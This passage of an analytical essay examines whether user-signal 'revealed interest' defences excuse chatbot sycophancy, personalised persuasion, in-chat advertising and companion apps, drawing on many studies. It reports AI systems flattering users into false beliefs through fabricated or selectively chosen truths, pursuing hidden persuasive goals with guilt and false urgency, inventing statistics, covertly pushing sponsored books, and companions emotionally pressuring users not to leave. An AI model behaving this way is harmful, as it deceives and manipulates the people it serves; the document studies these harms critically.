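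A company might blame the most serious cases on credulous users. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, challenge this with a simulated user who makes no errors of reasoning. She might want to know whether vaccines are safe, and she starts out thinking it equally likely that they are or are not. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

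1. She states an opinion, which is more likely to be the one she currently finds more probable.
2. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence.
3. It reports one of them to her.
4. She updates her belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

An impartial chatbot reports one piece at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports what she has just said, and invents it if necessary. Each real piece of evidence has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth, so a report that she trusts multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, in the direction it points. Twelve more reports on one side than on the other are enough to make her over 99 per cent sure:

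1.5¹² ≈ 130, or odds of 130 to 1

She almost never becomes this sure of something false within 100 rounds with an impartial chatbot, but she does so half the time with one that always flatters her, because her first remark is as likely to be wrong as right and every reply then supports it. Even a chatbot that flatters her in a tenth of its replies raises the risk significantly.

Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth reduces the danger but does not remove it. If vaccines are safe, a randomly chosen piece of evidence points the wrong way 40 per cent of the time. But a chatbot with two true pieces to choose from can find at least one that points the wrong way more often than not:

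1 − 0.6² = 64%

Whenever she expresses a doubt, the chatbot can therefore usually reinforce it without saying anything false.

Warning the user also helps. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might flatter her and tried to work out how often it did. She went wrong much less often than an unwarned user. But when the chatbot flattered her in 10 to 50 per cent of its replies, she still went wrong significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above that level, she could spot the flattery and discount it. Flattery was harder for her to detect when the chatbot selected truths than when it made things up, so the truthful flatterer misled her more often.

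The simulated user has no other source of information. A real person can ask a doctor or ring her sister, so she might still be safer even if she reasons less well. But people can lose that protection, as Eugene Torres did when he cut ties with his family on a chatbot's advice. Chandra and colleagues describe him as an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. He kept spiralling even after he began to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him. Cases like his have led to lawsuits.

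A warning can still matter to consent even if it leaves some risk, since adults may accept risks they understand. But the simulation undermines the claim that a user who was told about sycophancy and still went wrong must have been careless.

### When agreement is the right answer

Withholding agreement also does harm, which critics of sycophancy can forget. A woman whose partner blames her for his temper may need somebody to tell her plainly that she is not at fault. An assistant that answered her with a balanced list of considerations would fail her, and sounding neutral would not make it more honest. Encouragement has practical value too. A beginner who hears only about the flaws in his first program may not write a second, and a frightened patient may take in more from a kind doctor.

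Aristotle distinguished two kinds of people who are too agreeable. The obsequious person aims only to please, while the flatterer pleases people for his own advantage. A language model doesn't make money by pleasing users, but a company whose revenue depends on approval does, so the charge of flattery fits the company better than the model. On this view, the motive makes the behaviour wrong, whereas an account based on harm would object to the result, whatever the motive. Sharma and colleagues take the harm-based approach in their Claude study, asking whether a conversation leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that aren't true to their own values.

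Researchers don't agree about which behaviours count as sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, 94 per cent of whom considered sycophancy a significant problem. But when the experts rated 24 examples, they often disagreed with one another about how sycophantic each one was. Most thought it was sycophantic to abandon a correct answer under pressure or to select information that supported the user's opinion. On average, they were close to neutral about deferential wording and a gentle tone.

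A model's sycophancy score can depend on which kind of sycophancy the test measures. Ye and colleagues compare two well-known tests. One measures whether a model abandons facts when a user objects, and it ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model. The other measures how a model validates people who ask for personal advice, and it ranked Gemini as the least sycophantic. Both rankings could be right, since a model may hold to facts when a user objects and still side with everyone who asks for personal advice, or do the opposite.

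### Separating tone from truth

Judging tone and content separately makes these disputes easier to handle. One experiment in the *Science* study varied the two independently. Whether replies sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like had no significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right or were willing to make amends. Whether the reply took their side did change their minds. Ye and colleagues cite another experiment that found a similar division. Validating language mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while one-sided facts mainly made their opinions more extreme.

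A company should therefore be able to offer a kind assistant that still disagrees with people. But Ye and colleagues also cite research in which training models to be warm made them substantially more sycophantic, so a developer that wants a friendlier model has to check that the training has not also changed its answers.

According to Ye and colleagues, OpenAI's rules treat sycophancy mainly as a failure to give accurate information, while Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats it more as a failure of character in someone the user trusts. Neither document clearly addresses hedging, selective framing or leaving out the other side. This is a serious gap, because a chatbot could make no false statements and still mislead people in the way Chandra and colleagues describe.

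The evidence on whether newer models have improved is mixed. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported changes that reduced sycophancy, but Ye and colleagues note that the model was still substantially sycophantic on a test of personal advice. They also cite Anthropic's figures, which show that Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations where the user pushed back and 9 per cent where the user did not. The 7-point rise that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured in October 2026 suggests that personal information still makes models agree too readily. Developers' claims of progress may well be true for factual questions, where tests are easiest to write, but not for personal advice.

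### What the four tests leave standing

For tone, the defence mostly succeeds. A thumbs-up for a friendly manner is good evidence that the user likes it, and the user can see the tone of every reply. A warm reply need not trick or pressure anyone, and a user who dislikes it can ask for something drier. OpenAI's plan to let people choose among several personalities suits this kind of preference well, and the company needs no excuse for following it because doing so isn't wrong.

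The defence is much weaker when the assistant tells people what is true or right. Someone who asks whether they are in the wrong usually wants to know, but their approval shows only that they liked the answer, not whether it was correct. It is also doubtful that the system only followed users, because the company's choice of raters, its instructions to automated judges and its use of memory can each make the assistant more likely to agree with them.

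Whether the agreement is manipulative depends partly on what the answer leaves out. In the *Science* study, flattering replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Someone deciding whether to apologise needs that information, so on Klenk's account, a company that rewarded such replies only because they were popular would be manipulating its users. The study does not settle the Pepp test, because its flattering and critical replies differed in their reasons as well as their verdicts. Separating the effects of the two would require repeating the experiment without the reasons.

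Consent does not excuse sycophancy towards most people who have not asked for flattery. Participants in the *Science* study often described the sycophantic model as objective, fair or honest. They thought they were getting an independent opinion, so they had not agreed to have their own repeated back to them. The novelist, by contrast, agreed to flattery by asking for a month of praise.

The usual proposal for repairing the signal is to ask people later. OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, and Sharma and colleagues suggest training on how things turned out for users over time. Delayed ratings should catch someone who sends a message the assistant wrote and regrets it by morning, but they are less likely to catch someone who still believes something false a month later. Signs that the user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of the Claude conversations,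 and signs that the user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 per cent. The second figure probably misses many people who never returned to complain, but a company that relied on delayed ratings alone could still overlook a large part of the harm.

It would also need checks that don't depend on the user's opinion. For factual questions, a developer can test whether the model agrees with claims the developer knows are false. Quarrels seldom have a known correct answer, but an investigator could rewrite Nora's messages as her brother might have written them, keeping the same events, and give them to the assistant in a fresh conversation. If the assistant told him that he was right and should cut her off, its advice to Nora would have depended on who was asking.

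## How far the defence excuses personalised persuasion

The company behind Nora's assistant had no stake in whether she spoke to her brother. Suppose instead that a law firm runs the assistant and earns a fee whenever a family quarrel becomes a dispute over an inheritance. Nora types the same messages, and the firm's assistant uses them to work out how best to get her to hire a lawyer.

In personalised persuasion, a company fits its messages to what it knows about one person to change what that person believes or does. A persuader can take the signals that a feed would use to satisfy someone and use them instead to move that person towards a goal the persuader chose.

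A judge can tell the two cases apart by imagining that the user had given a different signal. If the horror fan had preferred comedies, his film service would have shown him comedies. If Nora had complained that her brother was careless rather than cruel, the firm's assistant would have changed its argument but still recommended a lawyer. Her signals affected only the argument, so the firm cannot use them to explain the recommendation.

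Krook (2025) writes in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that manipulation has typically relied on data about a person "collected by one party for use against the other". But much persuasion doesn't work against the person. A doctor who knows that a patient loves his grandchildren may mention them when urging him to take his blood pressure tablets, and few patients would object. The judge must therefore consider how a persuader uses what it knows, as well as whose goal it serves.

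### Three uses of the same fact

Tom mentions to his bank's assistant that he is anxious about money. The bank would like him to take out a loan that combines his existing debts, which would lower his monthly payments but might cost him more in the end. It could use his remark in any of these ways:

- **Choosing reasons.** The assistant talks about monthly payments and total cost, and leaves out the free travel insurance.
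- **Choosing an emotional appeal.** The assistant predicts that shame about letting his family down will work better on Tom than hope, and writes accordingly.
- **Choosing the moment.** The assistant holds the offer back until late at night, two days before his rent is due, when he has just checked his balance for the fourth time.

A good adviser chooses relevant reasons, but the assistant can still mislead Tom by mentioning the lower payments and leaving out the higher total. The truthful flatterer in Chandra and colleagues' simulation similarly misled its user with selected facts.

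Emotional appeals are harder to judge. Fear can help Tom see a reason if the danger is real and the fear is proportionate. But if the assistant would just as readily have used pride or envy to sell more loans, the bank is indifferent to whether the feeling suits his situation. On Klenk's account, that indifference makes the influence manipulative.

The late-night offer is the hardest to defend, because the loan is no better at midnight and Tom's judgement is probably worse. Timing can also be innocent, as when a bank warns a customer the evening before a charge that will overdraw his account. The judge should ask whether the message is more useful at that moment or the person is just less careful then. A bank that leaves its offer open until the following afternoon is much easier to defend than one that gives Tom ten minutes.

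Researchers usually classify tailoring by other features. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites a scheme with three strategies: signalling that a message is meant for the user, giving users information about themselves, and matching the content to what drives the behaviour. Both the honest reasons and the appeal to shame could count as matched content, so an experiment can show that tailoring works without showing whether the method was objectionable.

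### How much personalisation adds

The best-known evidence that personalisation matters is an experiment in which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 2025) paired 900 people with either a human or GPT-4 for ten-minute debates on American political and social questions. In half the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

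When GPT-4 had participants' personal details, the odds that they ended up in closer agreement with their opponent were 81.2 per cent higher than in debates between two people without such details. When GPT-4 with the details and a human debater were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time. Without the details, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human. Giving human debaters the details did not make them more persuasive.

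This is weaker evidence for personalisation than it looks, because it compares an AI that had the details with humans who did not. Comparing GPT-4 with the details to GPT-4 without them isolates the effect of personalisation. The article originally reported a significant difference there, but in September 2026 *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a miscalculation. The personal details raised the odds by an estimated 48.7 per cent, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight reduction to an increase of 127.6 per cent. The experiment was too small to show whether personalisation added anything.

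A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that personalisation made language models slightly more persuasive. It had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models, which tried to move them towards a set position on one of 707 political issues. To personalise the replies, the researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons for holding it, trained others on conversations that included personal data, and used a reward model with access to such data to choose replies. On average, personalisation moved opinions by a further 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method in any of the studies added more than 1 point. By comparison, telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

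The results of smaller studies conflict. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found across seven sub-studies with 1,788 people that messages ChatGPT had matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more influential than general ones. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no advantage for political messages that GPT-4 had tailored to demographic attributes. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), who ran that study, warned in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* against reading too much into the result because they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

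Personalisation can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more money than general ones in only one of two studies, and appeals personalised to the wrong sort of person did worse than general ones in both. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a personalised AI debater was less persuasive than arguments people simply read, but one that also used made-up statistics was more persuasive.

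These experiments mostly measure how much more persuasive a model becomes when it is given information about the person in advance. In conversation, a model can tailor its argument without that information, because people tell it what they think. In the large British study, talking to a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by a similar model. Part of that gain may come from answering each person's particular objections, an effect the 0.43-point figure leaves out.

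### Volume, speed and accuracy

Personal data explain little of the persuasive effect. The British study traced much of it to the number of checkable claims a model made. The most persuasive combination of settings had an estimated effect of 15.9 points and produced about 22 such claims per conversation, compared with an average of fewer than six.

The more persuasive models were also less accurate. About 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate under the most persuasive settings, against 16 per cent on average. When the researchers told a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 to concentrate on facts, its accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent of the total. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product, because telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. A developer could therefore probably remove many of them without losing much persuasiveness, which makes them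 harder to excuse.

One of the study's methods shows how a signal can become a means of persuasion. A chatbot's reward model normally predicts which answer people will prefer. The researchers instead trained one on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would do most to change the person's mind. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two open models and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Although the engineering is almost the same as in ordinary chatbot training, this system can't reasonably be described as giving people what they wanted.

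*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments with 6,923 people that compared AI with skilled human persuaders. AI moved political opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. When people could donate to Save the Children out of a £1 bonus, AI increased donations by 21p, while professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm increased them by 7p.

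The AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human-length messages at human speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also very poor at noticing inaccuracy, since the share of false claims they heard was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

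A defender can rightly say that facts are reasons, so a model that supplies them is persuading honestly if they are true and people can weigh them. But 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes is more than two a minute, and a listener may end up judging the case by the number of claims. A company that adds claims without checking them, because a larger number is more persuasive, is offering something that only looks like an argument.

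The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. This is reassuring about people's long-term opinions, but less so about elections and purchases, where an opinion only has to last until the person votes or pays.

### Signals that nobody chose to send

Users decide what to type, but they cannot easily withhold bodily signals, which Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Sensed but Not Told*. Twenty-four volunteers wearing virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot that opposed their opinions. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone.

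Before participants knew about this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements. Across the experiment, participants moved towards its position in 53 per cent of the conversations where it had the measurements and 26 per cent of those where it did not. The sample is tiny, and the chatbot received the measurements and the instructions together, so the instructions alone may have caused some of the difference. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the measurements, which may have made it sound more certain.

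Even so, the experiment shows how broadly a company could define "signal". A widening pupil is not a choice, so it cannot reveal a preference in the sense the defence requires. The experiment is also the closest of these to Tom's late-night offer, because its method adapts to a person's state from moment to moment.

### A hidden goal without instructions to manipulate

A company may say that it gave its model a goal and told it to behave honestly. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested roughly this arrangement with Gemini 3 Pro in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for tasks about public policy, investment or health supplements. Two groups talked to a model with a hidden goal, which was instructed to use manipulative tactics in one group and not to deceive in the other. A third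 group read one-sided information cards.

The researchers counted tactics such as appeals to guilt and false urgency in the policy conversations. These appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies from the model told to use them, and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the model told only to pursue its goal without deceiving anyone. A company that gives a model a persuasive goal therefore can't assume that forbidding deception will prevent manipulation.

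The tactics did not work reliably. On public policy, both models changed opinions more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two models. Results were strongest for investment and weakest for health, where the model without instructions to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end in the intended change. The study did not test personalisation, so it is unknown whether an appeal to guilt tailored to one person would work better.

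An attempt to manipulate someone can be wrong even if it fails, as when a doctor hides a risk that her patient already knows about. A company therefore cannot answer a charge of manipulation just by showing that users did not change their minds.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to persuade them otherwise. Between late 2024 and early 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there without telling the members. In some cases they first used a second model to infer the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, so that they could tailor the reply. Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor.

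When the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, many members were furious. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. They defended the experiment by arguing that it had social value and that telling people in advance would have made a realistic test impossible. That may be a reason for doing the research, but it is a different defence from saying that the members wanted it.

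The revealed-interest defence gives the members little ground for complaint, because they had clearly signalled their interest by writing down an opinion, explaining it and asking strangers to argue with them. Their anger suggests that people who welcome persuasion still care who is persuading them and how. They had agreed to hear arguments from other members under the forum's rules, which did not allow undisclosed AI comments.

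The experiment combined hidden AI, profiling and false life stories, so it shows little about which of these members minded most. The people who complained may also not have been typical. A better test would be to tell members about the AI in advance and let each one choose whether it could read their old posts. Some would probably agree, since they come to the forum for good arguments.

### Answering a person's own reasons

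The most favourable case for personalised persuasion comes from a study by the psychologist Thomas Costello and colleagues. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them, and GPT-4 then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), the dialogues reduced belief in the theories by about 21 per cent, and the effect remained two months later.

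Here the use of personal information is legitimate because it helps the system address the user's own reason for a belief. A man who thinks the moon landings were faked because the flag seems to wave needs an explanation of why it looks that way. Giving him one treats him as someone who can follow an argument. Telling him about moon rocks would ignore his reason, and telling him that clever people like him reject conspiracy theories would sidestep it.

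But the revealed-interest defence is still the wrong way to justify these conversations. The man had signalled that he believed in the hoax, and a system that followed his interests would have sent him videos about the flag. The conversation was justified because the replies were relevant to his reasons and the conclusion was true. The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues cites other research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, so the same skill can instil such beliefs as well as correct them.

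### Advertising inside chatbots

By early 2026, companies that had once called advertising in chat a "last resort" were experimenting with it. In January, OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in ChatGPT for some American users. It said the adverts would be relevant to the conversation, appear below the answer with a clear label, and not affect the answer.

Companies often justify targeted advertising by its relevance, but this is only a partial justification. A man planning a camping trip may prefer an advert for tents to one for handbags, but a loan at a ruinous interest rate is also highly relevant to Tom, and a lawyer's advert is relevant to Nora. An advert is relevant if it fits the topic or if the person is likely to respond to it, and neither makes the product good for them.

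The position of the advert matters as well. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American readers to choose an e-book through a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The last column of the table shows how accurately people could later identify the books the system had promoted.

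| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade while hiding it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

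Simply putting sponsored books first in a chat made little difference, which supports keeping adverts separate from answers. With persuasion in the answer, 39 more readers in every 100 chose a sponsored book than on the search page. Relevance cannot explain this difference, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books suited people no better on average than the others. Labels and a warning did not significantly reduce the effect.

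A seller could cite the readers' apparent satisfaction, but it doesn't show that they would have preferred their book to the others if the chatbot had described them all fairly. When offered a dollar instead of their book, those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as anyone else, and most still kept it after learning of the persuasion. Keeping the book shows only that it was worth more to them than a dollar. The tactics most closely associated with success were raising doubts about the unsponsored books and giving them perfunctory descriptions, which denied readers a fair comparison.

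The study involved cheap books and a single session, and a bad choice of loan or medicine would matter more than a bad choice of book. An early experiment in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) went further by having models draw personal details out of users before placing sponsored content in the models' replies. That combines the weaknesses of both practices, because users think the details they share will improve the answer.

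A judge can test a sponsored recommendation by asking whether the assistant would have made it without the payment. The company can check this by running the same conversations with the sponsorship switched off. If the recommendation disappears, the assistant made it because of the payment, even if the user's words provided the opportunity.

### What the four premises require of a persuader

All four premises can hold when the person sets the goal. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to use anything it knows about her to get her to stop smoking, including guilt, and to message her on Friday evenings, when her resolve is weakest. The assistant may then choose which reasons to give, which feelings to appeal to and when to message her, provided that what it says is true and she can tell it to stop.

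Without such a request, the first premise usually fails. Tom's remark shows that he would like to worry less about money, but the bank still has to show that he wants a loan. The second premise fails whenever the persuasion works. If the bank talked Tom into applying, it cannot use his application as evidence that it followed his wishes.

Whether personalised persuasion satisfies the third premise depends on the method. A system satisfies it by answering a person's own reasons with true and balanced facts, but not by waiting for a weak moment or disparaging the alternatives. Companies that select replies by how far they shift opinions are in a difficult position even when the replies look reasonable, because under the Pepp test the question is whether a behaviour persists by bypassing judgement. They would need to show that the replies scored highly because their arguments were accurate and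 fairly put.

The fourth premise requires people to know that someone is trying to persuade them and towards what end. A small label seems to do little, but fuller disclosure may do more. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface that pointed out each manipulative tactic during the conversation and explained the incentive behind it. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the model's aim than those of people without the interface. Such a tool works only if the aim can be identified, and the company that set the aim can do that most easily.

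The law firm could meet this requirement by telling Nora at the start that it earns a fee if she hires a lawyer, and by having the assistant mention mediation and the cost of losing. If she still hired a lawyer after a few days' thought, she would have accepted the ordinary risks of a lawsuit. But if the firm had kept quiet about the fee and made its offer on the night of her worst argument, her messages would be the best evidence against it, because they would show how it knew when to approach her.

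## How far the defence excuses companion apps

The law firm used conversation to get Nora's business, but a companion app, a chatbot offered as a friend, partner or confidant, sells the conversation itself. These apps provide some of the best and worst cases for the revealed-interest defence. People come back by choice, and many say the app comforts them. But an attached user also sends more messages, stays longer and keeps paying, and companies build these products on those signals.

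### How an app learns from attachment

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the companion app Chai selected replies to keep users talking. The researchers automatically labelled chatbot replies from 50 million partial conversations. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote anything back. They trained a reward model to predict these labels, and the app then drafted several replies to each message and sent the one with the highest score. In tests on Chai's users, the method lengthened the average conversation by up to 70 per cent and increased the number of people who kept returning by more than 30 per cent.

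Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is going to bed. If it wishes her good night, she closes the app and the reply counts as a failure. If it says that it will be lonely without her, and she answers that this is a bit creepy, the reply counts as a success, because the label records that she answered but not why.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the more elaborate system that Meta uses for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users' own behaviour was too noisy to provide the main reward, so that came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Meta also used two user signals to help select training examples, a thumbs-up and whether the person carried on within ten minutes. It then tested each new model on users for seven days, and the best one raised Meta's measure of engagement depth by 19.4 per cent. Meta can't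 say that it simply followed its users, because it chose engagement as the goal and annotators supplied most of the reward. A seven-day test would also miss any dependence that takes a month to develop.

According to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot had sent it. This is only a correlation, and people who are already absorbed may be more likely both to flirt and to keep talking. But a reward model that predicts whether a conversation will continue can learn the pattern whatever its cause.

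### Relief from loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest experiments in the apps' favour. In one, people spent 15 minutes either talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by about 7 points after either kind of conversation. It did not change significantly among people who watched YouTube and rose by 5 points among those who did nothing. The researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits, mostly because of one confusing question, but the results held when they included those people.

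In another experiment, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 only reported how lonely they felt. Each conversation reduced loneliness by about 6 points on average, but the benefit did not build up from one day to the next. Loneliness also declined gradually over the week in both groups, so that decline can't be attributed to the companion.

The researchers also compared a caring companion with a businesslike assistant built on the same model. The companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and the assistant by 2.1, mainly because people felt heard by the companion. A regulator who made companions businesslike would therefore remove most of their benefit to lonely people.

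Users' own accounts fit these results. Reviewers of Replika, one of the best-known companion apps, gave it 4.73 stars on average if they mentioned loneliness and 3.96 if they didn't. One reviewer, whose girlfriend had just left, had no one to talk to about it and found talking to Replika "relaxing and calming". *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 of whom volunteered that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, but critics should take such reports seriously.

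### Wanting more without benefiting more

In a longer trial, researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. By the end, people were slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Because everyone used the chatbot, the trial can't show whether it caused either change.

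People who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less. But they chose how long to use it, so some may have talked to it more because they were becoming lonelier for other reasons. The differences between randomly assigned groups were milder. The expressive voice kept people talking longest, but at the same level of use it left them less dependent than text did, so an engaging design is not automatically harmful. The voice's advantage over text faded among heavy users, however. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also less dependent.

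In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested warmth more directly. They adjusted a model's internal activity to produce versions ranging from a cold, formal one to one that joked, professed feelings and confided in the user. Over four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The table compares the warmer versions with the colder ones.

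| Measure | Warmer versions compared with colder ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found it, first session | 11 points higher out of 100 |
| How engaging people found it, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher, and the gap grew |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| Emotional and social health after a month | No significant difference |

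Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it. A gambler, for example, may still want to play the machines after he has stopped enjoying them. In this trial, 45 per cent of people came to both like and want the model more. Another 23 per cent came to want it more but like it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. The warmer versions produced about one extra such case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional.

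These figures cover one month and are not diagnoses. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model, and people can be sorry to see something end without depending on it. But the trial weakens the argument that people who keep returning must be gaining something. It also casts doubt on the second premise, since a month with a warmer model made people want AI companionship more. The moderately warm version was the most engaging and the one people became most attached to, so a company that tuned warmth for engagement alone would end up close to the setting that creates the most attachment.

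Participants in both trials talked to a research chatbot or to ChatGPT because a researcher had asked them to. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 people who already used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who stayed more engaged had lower wellbeing and spent less time with others in person. The link through lost company was small. An increase of one standard deviation in engagement went with a drop of 0.17 in time spent with people, and each unit of that time went with about 0.14 in wellbeing:

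0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations

The second survey measured company and wellbeing at the same time, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others first.

Experiments that ask people to stop using AI give clearer evidence about cause. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the break ended. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, so this is only indirect evidence about companions. But a company that makes companion apps could run the same experiment with volunteers, and a judge would learn far more from the results than from the company's usage figures.

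### When Replika changed

In 2023 Replika removed erotic role play from its app. De Freitas describes a study of Reddit posts which found that, after the change, users expressed more sadness and showed more signs of poor mental health than before, and wrote that their companion's personality had gone. In a survey for the same research, Replika users said they would mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology, and would mourn only a beloved pet more. They did not expect to be much more disappointed than if they lost a favourite app or game character, so their reaction looks more like grief than a customer's annoyance.

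The grief users feel when they lose an AI companion is good evidence that the attachment matters to them, and telling them they have only lost a toy ignores that evidence. But their grief doesn't show that the attachment was good for them, since people also grieve for partners who treated them badly.

The episode is also awkward for the defence because Replika's users had shown many times that they wanted the feature, and the company removed it anyway. It may have had good reasons, but it was using its own judgement, as Facebook did when it demoted sensational posts. The stronger the attachment the company has encouraged, the more warning it owes users before changing the product.

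### When a user says goodbye

A goodbye is a very clear signal that a user wants to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps responded to one. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's answer used an emotional tactic to prolong the conversation.

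Across five apps, an average of 37 per cent of answers tried to keep users from leaving, ranging from 13.5 per cent at Chai to 59 per cent at PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never did this, so a company can build a companion that lets users leave.

The researchers defined manipulation broadly. About a third of the tactics they counted suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and friends often say "You're leaving already?" Others were harder to defend, such as telling the user "I exist solely for you". About one in eight described the character physically stopping the user from leaving, though that could be part of the story if the user had asked for a drama.

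The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye message and received one of six replies. After the reply, they could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table shows four of the replies.

| Chatbot's answer to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.2 | 16 seconds |
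| It wants to say one more thing | 3.6 | 98 seconds |
| It grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 seconds |
| It exists only for the user and needs them | 0.9 | 42 seconds |

Curiosity explained why people stayed when the chatbot hinted that it had more to say, and anger helped explain the extra messages after every tactic. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many stayed polite, and one offered to come back after eight that evening. Chai's simplest labelling rule would have counted every chatbot reply that drew another message as a success.

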